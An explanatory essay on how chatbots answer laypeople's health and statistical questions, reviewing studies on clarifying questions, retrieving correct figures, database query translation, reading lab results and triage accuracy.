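A model can make up for an incomplete question with a clarifying question, the nearest thing a chat interface has to a librarian's reference interview. A clarifying question is worthwhile if the possible answers would lead to different replies. If someone asks for the local unemployment rate, the reply depends on which town they mean. If someone asks what ferritin is, the definition is the same whatever their age or medicines, so asking about these would only waste their time.

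In medicine, a patient's answers to follow-up questions often change the reply. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 British study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. For 66 of them, this diagnosis matched the final one. A chatbot has no referral letter, so it depends even more on the history.

Current models can ask users for missing context, but they often don't unless told to. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two versions of Google's Gemini. The ordinary version asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the version the researchers had trained and prompted to seek context asked at least one in 96%. One participant who wanted to understand a test result was asked about recent infections, surgery or injuries.

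The best evidence that this improves accuracy comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), another Google study. *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user decide what to say, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, two with the standard questions that medical students learn and two with questions the model chose. For 517 users who had a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, doctors then judged whether the chatbot's list of five possible causes included that diagnosis.

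The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that left users to decide what to mention. The standard questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement from interviewing is direct evidence about the first loss in the Oxford trial, and it comes from people with real symptoms. It is not evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it. The diagnoses were self-reported, and the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is out of date.

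Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask questions, which is one of their main skills, and the result may be different when they can. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a test in which trainee doctors and language models each interviewed the same simulated patients about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. Simulated patients are a poor guide to how laypeople behave, but the comparison is reasonably fair because both groups interviewed the same ones. The test does not show how much of the doctors' advantage came from asking better questions and how much came from better reasoning.

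Telling a model to ask questions does not ensure that it asks the right ones. Hua and colleagues reran their scripts with a short instruction to begin with the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem was. All 12 first replies now asked at least three relevant questions, and none gave self-care advice before the patient had answered. In a further test, a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only when asked, until a scripted remark about skipping insulin revealed the diabetes. Before that remark, the models uncovered the diabetes, the most important fact, in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. By contrast, they learned of the long car journey in all six conversations about the sore calf, with or without the instruction.

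Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructing models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse. A fixed list of standard questions avoids some of this, since a model that always asks about long-term illness and medicines would have found the diabetes. However, people with minor problems, such as a splinter, would have to answer the same questions.

### What asking costs the user

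The most obvious drawback of asking users for context is that it takes time. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the version that sought context and 3.69 with the ordinary one. The difference came from people trying to find the cause of their symptoms, whose conversations grew from 3.29 turns to 4.96. For other questions, such as how to manage a known condition, length did not change significantly.

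Most people seem willing to spend an extra turn or two. In an earlier round of interviews, 8 of 10 participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and one compared it to talking to a doctor. The 130 participants in the main study found the version that sought context more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference between the two versions on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would use next time. These are all opinions about the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were right.

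Users also have to notice the model's questions. In another round of interviews, the model placed its questions within or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Several had been skimming, and one thought they were "just questions for me to ask myself". The researchers later moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation, and people began to reply. Their main study therefore tested the new layout and the new behaviour together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

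Hua and colleagues describe a more serious version of the same problem. In July 2026, they typed the vomiting patient's first message into ChatGPT itself. The reply asked about major medical conditions only at the end, after advice about sipping fluids and eating toast. A patient who felt too ill to finish reading would have left thinking it was food poisoning. Putting the questions first solves this for most complaints, but in a possible emergency the warning to get help has to come before the questions, because the patient may not stay to answer them.

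*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the third Google study, found little sign that a long interview drives people away. It followed 802 American adults who used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One version had only basic instructions, while the other collected the person's symptoms and history and then helped them draw up a list of questions for the doctor. People abandoned the conversation at almost the same rate with both, 41.1% and 42.5%. Both rates are high, so many people will stop before giving the model enough information, whichever way it asks.

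In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who had used the structured version felt prepared for the appointment, compared with 57.0% of the others. Doctors who read a sample of completed conversations, without knowing how the study worked, also rated the structured version's preparation as more thorough. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. People who feel well prepared may not be, and the study did not measure what happened in the appointment. But leaving something out matters less here than in self-diagnosis, because the doctor can still ask about it.

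### What people ask about climate

All of these trials concern health. For climate data, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 6,070 questions that people asked language models with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a test for these models that its makers generated from graduate-level textbooks. About half of the real questions came from a climate chatbot for the French public, and the rest came from general chatbot logs.

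About 60% of the questions in the ClimaQA test were requests to look up a fact, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than among real users' questions. The test concentrated on the physics of the atmosphere and had almost nothing on climate policy or the switch to clean energy, which many users asked about. Users also wanted advice or help with writing, and expected a few paragraphs or a list, while most ClimaQA questions called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer. These differences in purpose and answer format remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science.

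Given this comparison, a high score on ClimaQA is weak evidence that a model can help a layperson. The comparison covers only one family of tests, and it does not show that models answer the real questions badly. As with the medical exams, someone has already supplied the details needed to answer the test question. "Should I worry about flooding if I buy this house?" is a request for advice, and a useful answer depends on where the house is, how long the buyer means to stay and whether they can get insurance. Liu and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation in the general chatbot logs, so their results do not show how often the model asked for such details or the user supplied them later.

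## Retrieving the right figure

Even when someone asks a complete question, the chat interface has to find the right figure. The model may recall it from training, read it in a document or request it from a database, and researchers have found that all three methods can produce plausible but wrong figures.

### Recall from training

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested how well eight models recalled population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. They asked the models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and compared the answers with official figures. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones.

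The models knew a lot about Africa in other respects. On a larger set of questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of those on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. Someone who tests a chatbot with a few questions about capitals and presidents would greatly overestimate the accuracy of its figures.

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the data's format. The statistics are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on running prose. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits a result they cite from LocalBench, a test about American counties, where accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. A café owner who wants her town's unemployment rate is asking for this kind of local number.

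The Nigerian score needs careful interpretation because 81 of the 100 questions come from a single survey report, and a model that had learned the report's contents would have scored far higher. Afolabi and colleagues also told the models to reply with only the answer and counted refusals as wrong, so the scores don't distinguish invented figures from admissions of ignorance.

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) gives examples of invented figures. In June 2025, its researchers asked a range of AI tools for the percentage change in UK gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) in each quarter of 1973. According to the Office for National Statistics, the changes were 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1, running without web access, answered four times in one conversation, with different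 figures each time. For the first quarter it gave 0.5%, then −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%.

These growth rates are all believable, so a user who asked only once would have had no warning. Asking again is an easy way to expose a guess, though a model can repeat the same wrong number. DeepSeek, which the researchers also ran offline, at least labelled its figures as hypothetical.

### Reading a document

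Giving the model the right document did not solve the problem in a test by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), even though the model then only had to copy. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) used the test to argue for a different approach. According to the procedure quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the researchers asked for a table of growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. They told the model to take the data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and entered the prompt 25 times.

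ChatGPT was right 34% of the time over ten runs in a single conversation, 17% over ten separate conversations, and 14% over five runs with the report itself loaded. These percentages presumably count individual figures, because 34% can't be a share of ten whole tables. Each table should contain 56 growth rates (seven countries times eight years), so at 14% accuracy, about 48 of the figures in an average table would be wrong.

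The differences between the set-ups are less certain than the poor results. Runs in the same conversation are not independent, because the model can copy its own earlier table, so one good or bad start may have affected all ten. The result with the report loaded comes from only five runs, also in one conversation. It is weak evidence that the report made things worse, but it shows that loading a source does not guarantee the model will copy it correctly.

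The ChatGPT version behind these figures is probably at least a year old. Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, described what appears to be the same test in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* in December 2025. Current models may well read long tables better. Kroese wrote that most of the wrong numbers were close to the true ones, which is arguably more dangerous than being wildly wrong because such errors are harder to detect.

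*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) gives an example in which a request for a government debt figure produced 117.1. The *World Economic Outlook* of October 2024 gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts some of the government's financial assets. The answer matched neither figure but fell between them, so a reader who knew roughly how large the debt was would have had no reason to doubt it.

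The tools with web access in the Market Research Society's test had to find a document before they could read it. Their answers for 1973 varied widely:

| Tool | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ONS figures | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
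| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity, first attempt | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Claude | no answer | | | |

ChatGPT came close to the right figure. It had apparently read its source correctly, but the source was an old ONS page with data ending in 2018. The ONS later revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 by 0.1 percentage points each and left the old page online at almost the same address as the new one. A statistician who works with British data would probably check for a later version. Google's summary was badly wrong even though the correct ONS page was the first search result below it.

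This test covered one question, with few repeats, on products that have since changed, so its results can't be used to rank the tools. Out-of-date pages are a more lasting problem, because a model can read a page perfectly and still miss a newer one. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD warns that the same may happen with statistical series that an agency has discontinued or replaced.

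A document can also be false from the start. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment by Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how websites get into AI answers. In March 2026, Yesilyurt had GPT-4.1 generate roughly 50,000 pages of statistics on topics such as online shopping and marketing in 200 countries, and published them without checking any of the numbers. The site cost about $50. ChatGPT's software fetched its pages about 72,000 times in 30 days.

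*Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reports that within seven months of the site's launch, its invented figures had reached an academic article and a bank's research note. The site's 72,000 visits do not mean 72,000 false answers, because a page can be fetched without being quoted. But the professionals who cited the figures did not notice that they were false either. An invented page about a well-known series, such as inflation, has to compete with pages from official agencies. For a question about online shopping in a small country, an invented page may be the only one that seems to fit.

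### StatGPT and the database

The IMF built StatGPT with the software company EPAM Systems to use query translation instead of relying on a language model's recall or on web pages. If someone asks how fast Canada's economy grew in 2024, a language model writes a request with codes for the dataset, country, indicator and year. The request follows SDMX, a standard that statistical agencies have used to exchange data since the early 2000s. The database of the agency that holds the data returns the published value, and a language model puts it into a reply.

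Tebrake and colleagues promise that users get the exact published figure "every time". This is credible for the lookup, because a database retrieves stored values rather than predicting them, and the same request returns the same entry until the agency revises it. The promise does not hold if the request is for the wrong entry. A model could in principle also miscopy the value into the reply, but it has only a few numbers to copy instead of a whole report.

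More than 100 representatives of statistical organisations evaluated the second version of StatGPT on eight public datasets, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*. The Market Research Society's researchers considered the approach sound, but in July 2025 they had seen only demonstrations, and StatGPT was not connected to the main British databases. The method works only where an agency lets outside software query its data. The organisations behind SDMX have said they will work on making official statistics machine-readable for AI systems more generally.

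Tebrake and colleagues suggest that people who use an ordinary chatbot in the meantime ask first about the broad topic, then about a particular dataset, and only then for the figure. This requires the user to recognise the right dataset when it appears in the chatbot's answer.

### Which growth rate?

The phrase "economic growth" can match more than one entry in a database. *StatGPT*, a presentation for the IMF (Hurree Gobin, 2024), lists 15 places to look for indicators of growth and inflation in the United States alone. Tebrake's slides add 11 statistics that could fit a request for such indicators, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and several price indices.

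Even people who agree to use GDP can end up with different numbers. The American statistical agency reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the same pace for a year. Britain's ONS reports the change from the previous quarter. If both economies grew by 0.5% in a quarter, the American headline figure would be 2.0%, since 1.005 to the fourth power is about 1.020, and the British one would be 0.5%. A chatbot that retrieved both figures correctly could still wrongly tell the user that the American economy was growing four times as fast.

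Growth figures also differ in whether they include inflation. If the value of output rises by 5% and prices rise by 3%, real growth is about 1.9%. A shopkeeper comparing her takings with the economy needs the 5%, because her takings include price rises too. Someone who wants to know whether the country is producing more needs the 1.9%. Both figures are correct answers to the question "how much did the economy grow?"

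Other statistics can mislead in similar ways. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) point out that one Dutch table may count biomass as green energy while another excludes it. A municipality can also merge into a larger neighbour, so a comparison over time may show a jump in the neighbour's population when nobody has moved.

StatGPT's lookup can't settle any of these choices, so the software must either use a sensible default or ask the user what the figure is for. A default such as annual real GDP growth will suit many people. Naming the chosen series in the reply helps those who know the alternatives, but a layperson who sees "seasonally adjusted, annual rate" may not realise that there was a choice.

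### Requests that run and are wrong

Lageweg and colleagues tested how well current models translate questions into SQL, a language that many databases accept, using 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands. One question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The correct request contains one code for primary schools, another for Roman Catholic schools and a third, A041906, for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. If the model writes A041907 instead, the database returns figures for schools with 101 to 201 pupils without an error message.

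The expected answer to this question is 13,755, the total number of pupils at all small schools in the country, averaged over the two years. Many people would read the question as asking about the size of a typical small school. A model that read it that way would be marked wrong, even though its reading was reasonable.

When given the right tables, GPT-6 Sol wrote requests in English that almost always ran. Only 1% failed with an error the software could detect, but nearly 18% lacked a category they needed. The other three models, from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, missed a category in 19% to 23% of their requests. In most of these cases, the model had used a wrong code rather than leaving the category out, and a user would have received a number each time.

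All four models selected wrong categories on 45 of the 307 English questions that they all answered, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the questions and tables. On those 45 questions, asking a second chatbot would have produced another wrong selection. The models may have made different mistakes, though, so a user who compared their answers might still have noticed a disagreement.

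In practice, the software also has to find the right table among more than a thousand. Lageweg and colleagues used a separate search program for this, and its top five results included every table needed for only 65% of the English questions. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how much the returned numbers overlapped with the expected ones. GPT-6 scored 0.74 when given the right tables and 0.52 when not, so much of the error would persist even with a perfect search.

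The same test had a stricter score that also required the output to have the expected columns. GPT-6 got only about 10% on it, but that score is misleading for this purpose. When asked how much electricity a sector in the town of Amstelveen had received in 2010, GPT-6 returned the right value, which would have satisfied a layperson, but scored zero because it left out columns naming the town, year and sector.

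The test was artificial in other ways. Software generated most of the questions and experts corrected them, so the questions contain more detail than people usually give. Real questions would probably be harder to translate. On the other hand, the models worked from a single prompt, while a commercial product can let a model inspect the result and try again.

Selecting the right data is not always enough, because the database may also have to add up or average the values. Suppose a table lists two towns. One has 1,000 people with an average income of 50,000 euros, and the other has 9,000 people with an average income of 30,000. Someone asks for the average income across both towns. The model finds the column of average incomes and tells the database to take its mean:

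(50,000 + 30,000) ÷ 2 = 40,000

This treats the small town as if it had as many people as the large one. The correct calculation multiplies each average by the number of people behind it:

(1,000 × 50,000 + 9,000 × 30,000) ÷ 10,000 = 32,000

The first answer is 25% too high, but the request runs, both input values are correct, and 40,000 lies between them, as an average should. A statistician might notice that nine in ten people live in the town where the average is 30,000, so the overall average cannot be 40,000. A layperson who sees only the final sentence does not know that the towns differ in size.

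Totals cause a similar problem. Many statistical tables have a row for men, a row for women and a row for both together. If a model's query adds up the whole column, it counts everyone twice. People might notice this error in a national population figure, but few would notice it in a count of bicycle thefts.

### What people who know SQL can catch

People who can read SQL have a chance to catch these mistakes before they rely on the answer. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used an interface based on GPT-4o that wrote SQL they could edit, and the other ten wrote their own. All 20 worked through the same 12 tasks.

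The group with the model answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the group that wrote by hand. The p-value was 0.08, which means if the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

With ten people in each group, one person can noticeably change the result. The gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 14 when Ipeirotis and Zheng left out one session in which the system kept timing out. The 18-point gap and its p-value imply a rough 95% range from about 2 points in the model's favour to about 38 points in favour of writing by hand. The study therefore can't show that the model made people less accurate, but it also doesn't support the idea that the model made them much more accurate.

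People using the model finished each task 31% faster, and this difference was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). But they were also wrong more often, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the model and 4.2 by hand. The faster method may suit someone who needs a rough first look, but it has little benefit for someone who needs one answer and will act on it, because that answer is more likely to be wrong.

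Most of the wrong answers were plausible tables with no error message. Participants' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict whether their answers were right, although only 11 of the 20 recordings were clear enough to analyse. The tasks included hints about which columns to use. A layperson would have no such hints and could not read the SQL, but the study did not test laypeople, and models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

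The comparison with writing SQL by hand also leaves out what people who don't know SQL would otherwise do. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite an older system, NaLIR, which was tested on people who knew little SQL. These users completed 88 of 98 tasks by asking in ordinary language, compared with 56 using a search page with filters. For them, a translation that sometimes fails may be better than the alternative, particularly if the interface helps them see how it reached the answer.

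### Questions the data cannot answer

Sometimes no correct request is possible. If the table of two towns gave average incomes but not populations, the software would have to find the populations elsewhere to calculate the combined average. If the table gave median incomes (the income of the person in the middle), even the populations would not help, because two towns' medians do not determine the median of both together. A statistician would say so and look for the individual incomes. A model can still write a request that averages the two medians, and the database will run it.

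Lageweg and colleagues list several other causes. The data may be missing, the question may be ambiguous, or an agency may have changed how it calculates a figure. For example, the method for electricity prices in the Dutch consumer price index changed in 2023, so a comparison across that year may partly reflect the change in method. A question can also contain a false premise, as when a user asks which Dutch cities have more inhabitants than Amsterdam, the country's largest city.

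Their test contains none of these unanswerable questions, which they leave to future work, so its scores do not measure whether models can detect when no answer exists. This matters more for laypeople than for specialists, who know roughly what an agency collects and rarely ask for data it could not have.

Ordinary software can easily detect some cases. Lageweg and colleagues attached a description to each Dutch table, including the unit of each measure, and their software treats certain calculations as errors, such as adding a weight to a sum of money. A similar rule could block a request for the unweighted mean of two towns' incomes if the description marked the figures as averages per person. The rule would not detect that a model had chosen the wrong size of school.

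An empty result is harder to interpret. If a query for burglaries in a village returns no figure, there may have been none, the agency may not have collected the figure, or it may be withholding a small number to protect people's privacy. The model may also have used a code that does not exist in that table. Only the first explanation justifies telling someone the village had no burglaries.

Making a model decline more often also makes it reject questions it could have answered. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the answerable ones. It would correctly decline 40 questions and wrongly decline 95. In the Market Research Society's test, the first source Claude found was the right ONS page, but it gave no growth rates, apparently because it had looked at the annual data instead of the quarterly data. ChatGPT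 almost got the question right on the first day, then declined to answer it on the second.

When the model is unsure which data the user means, it can ask instead. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a system called DialSQL that offers a choice, for example between the amount and the number of sales. But in an earlier study they cite, people liked this general kind of dialogue least of the methods for correcting errors, and it often introduced new ones. Most people can say whether they mean money or items sold, but far fewer could choose between a price index and its "chained" version, which Tebrake lists as separate series, unless the chatbot first explained what difference it would make to them.

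## Correct data given the wrong meaning

A chat interface can find the right figure and still mislead the user about what it means. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) used 1,624 questions about patients' vital signs to test separately whether models could find values and interpret them. Most of the 17 models found a requested value more than 85% of the time. They did much worse when they had to compare or combine values, and some scored below 15%. A patient who asks for Tuesday's blood pressure will probably get it, but may get a wrong answer about whether it was higher than Monday's.

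In *SimulRAG*, Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a system that queries scientific simulators of climate, influenza and city traffic. These programs calculate what would happen under given conditions. A language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old) drafts several answers and splits them into individual claims. It also turns the question into simulator settings, such as a city, a year and an emissions path, and ordinary software runs the simulator. The model then checks its less certain claims against the output and rewrites any that conflict.

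Among roughly 21,000 claims, Xu and colleagues counted about 165 explicit errors, or 0.78%. In about 70% of these, the model had the correct output but misread the size or context of a number while rewriting a claim. Another 25% were misjudgements about whether the simulator could check a claim. Only 5% came from failing to turn a vague question into settings, probably because the test questions spelled out most of the settings and the software rejected any it could not use. The software had no similar check on the words used to describe a number.

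The 0.78% is not the share of false statements in the finished answers. The system scored between 0.64 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, on a separate measure of how well it kept true claims and dropped the rest. The breakdown by cause is more useful than the total.

One of the climate questions shows why the data is hard to interpret. The simulator projected that the Russian city of Syktyvkar would warm by 0.29°C, and the expected answer called this "modest". That was correct only because the question defined modest as 0.2°C to 1.0°C. Someone deciding whether to buy a house there would not supply a definition, so the model would have to choose one.

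### Rough measurements taken as exact

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave the newly launched ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. In his column, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he wrote that he panicked, went for a run and sent the result to his doctor.

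The doctor disagreed with the grade. Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably would not pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who is generally optimistic about AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

Much of the bad grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, whereas a watch estimates it. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can run low, by 13% on average, so someone with a true value of 40 might see about 35. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures. ChatGPT treated the estimate as exact. It also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too fuzzy to be the main basis for a judgement.

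ChatGPT advised Fowler to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he later had ChatGPT chart the data, he noticed that the rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch. The jumps may reflect a change in the watch rather than in his heart. A statistician who saw a series shift on the day the measurement method changed would suspect the method first.

MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* points out in the chatbot's defence that it told Fowler its grade rested on watch data alone, and that his medical records would allow a more useful score. But it told him this only after he asked whether he really deserved a failing grade. When he connected his records, which included his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, the grade rose only to a D. ChatGPT was still relying heavily on the VO2 max estimate, so the missing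 records explain only part of the error.

The grade also changed when Fowler repeated the question, ranging from F to B. In some conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age and sex or left out his recent blood tests. OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide swings, and that the model might weigh the connected sources a little differently each time. Given the same kind of data, Anthropic's Claude gave grades between C and B−. No agreed A-to-F scale exists for heart health, so part of this variation comes from the question. A cardiologist would probably have estimated his risk with an established formula instead of giving a letter grade. Both chatbots declined to estimate when he would die.

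This was one man's test of an early version, so it cannot show how often such errors happen. Fowler liked using the product to draw charts and answer narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. His doctor ordered a further blood test that neither chatbot had suggested, for a particle linked to heart disease. MedCity News wondered whether he needed the test or whether the doctor ordered it to reassure him.

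### The missing comparison group

A laboratory report usually prints a normal range, or reference interval, beside each result. Laboratories commonly set the range to cover the middle 95% of results from healthy people. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* explains that each test therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of giving an abnormal result for someone without disease.

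These chances add up quickly when a person has many tests at once. If a healthy person has 20 tests, and the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that all 20 are normal is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance of at least one abnormal result is therefore:

1 − 0.36 = 0.64, or 64%

On average, a healthy person who has 20 tests will have one abnormal result, and about 26% of such people will have two or more. Someone who pastes only the abnormal result into a chat window and asks what it means has left out the other 19. An accurate list of diseases that can cause a high reading may then mislead them, because the most likely explanation is that they are healthy and had many tests.

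Blood tests are not fully independent. Two liver enzymes tend to rise together, for example, so abnormal results cluster in fewer people. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* (Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2010) cites a screening programme in which eight blood tests gave at least one abnormal result in 20.6% of healthy people, compared with the 34% the formula predicts. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high for a real panel of 20 tests, but even a short panel flags many healthy people.

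A doctor looking at one slightly raised result out of 20 might say, "I'd expect about one of these in a healthy person. Yours is just over the line, the related tests are normal and you feel well, so we'll repeat it next month." The doctor would not say this about a potassium level far outside the range, because that can stop the heart. The meaning of a result depends on how far it is from the limit, the patient's earlier results and the reason for the test.

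The same test result can mean different things depending on why the person was tested. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. If 10 of 1,000 people who feel well have the disease, the test flags 9 of them and about 50 healthy people, so only 15% of those flagged (9 of 59) are ill. If a doctor instead orders the test for 1,000 people with typical symptoms, and 500 of them have the disease, it flags 450 ill people and 25 healthy ones, so 95% of those flagged are ill. A chatbot that is given the result but not the symptoms can't tell which case applies.

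Doctors do something similar, usually without the arithmetic. Houben and colleagues asked 87 Dutch family doctors to record how likely they thought disease was before ordering tests, and how they read the results afterward. The doctors read the results as normal for 48% of the 742 patients who had at least one abnormal result. They did so about two-thirds of the time when they had thought disease unlikely, compared with 20% when they had been sure of it. The study did not check whether the doctors were right, and the patients they considered healthy may also have had milder abnormalities.

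Doctors do not always catch false alarms, though. *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests* estimates that 1,000 of these tests in British general practice produce 236 false positives, followed by 710 extra GP appointments within six months. For liver tests in people with high blood pressure, *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* gives 261 false positives and 496 extra consultations. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) state their finding in their title, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. A chatbot that overstates what an abnormal result means is therefore repeating a common medical mistake.

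The normal range can also come from the wrong group. According to *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, the healthy people used to set a range should resemble the patient in everything except the disease. In January 2026, the Guardian asked Google for the normal range for liver blood tests. Google's AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent reports that experts feared seriously ill people would think their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments. Google removed the summary for that question.

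### Explaining results without the patient's history

Most published tests of chatbots on laboratory results used models that are now several generations old. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes an early test in which ChatGPT answered 50.7% of 65 questions correctly and another 23.1% partly correctly. The review's Spanish edition, *Aplicaciones y retos de ChatGPT en la medicina de laboratorio*, adds that 16.9% of the answers were wrong or misleading and the rest were irrelevant. Many of the errors concerned laboratory procedures and regulations, which few patients ask about.

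*Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* is closer to ordinary use, because its 53 questions came from patients on Yahoo! Answers. GPT-4 did better than four other models, but its answers could contain false statements or fail to account for the person's medical situation. The paper also describes earlier tests in which ChatGPT diagnosed liver injury from a single enzyme without considering the others. A specialist would read the enzymes together, because their pattern helps separate a liver problem from other causes.

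More recent work does not always measure whether the explanation is right. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults used an assistant built into a test version of a portal to read laboratory results. They gave it 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The main outcomes were usability, willingness to reuse the assistant and willingness to recommend it, so one that explained results badly but pleasantly could have scored just as well.

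People also misread results without a chatbot. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* cites an experiment with 1,817 American adults in which only 51% recognised that a raised HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was outside the normal range. One patient in another study did not know whether a "positive" result was good or bad. A current model would very probably explain both correctly. Explaining what a result means for a particular person is harder, because the model needs that person's medical history.

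When the history is available, a model can sometimes find something specialists overlooked. MedCity News describes Morgan, a 27-year-old with a rare autoimmune disease, whom a clinical trial had turned down because her records listed ulcerative colitis. She uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It suggested the same one, because the records pointed to a different, milder form of colitis that did not rule her out. It also found an old tonsil biopsy with a note to check for autoimmune disease. Her mother says nobody had acted on the note.

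Morgan's mother, Amy Gleason, a US government health adviser with a background in nursing, told this story at an industry event. The article does not report whether the trial accepted Morgan or whether a doctor confirmed the new reading. But language models are well suited to searching a thick file for an overlooked line, which a doctor can rarely do in a 15-minute appointment.

### Wrong urgency

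A reading can be right about the illness but wrong about how soon the person needs care. The best-known test of this is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, published in February 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. Three doctors assigned each of the 60 vignettes one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

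The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each vignette, for 960 responses in total. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle such as lack of insurance, or included a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Half the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency. Among these, ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of responses for patients who needed a doctor within weeks, but in only 35% for those who could stay at home. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

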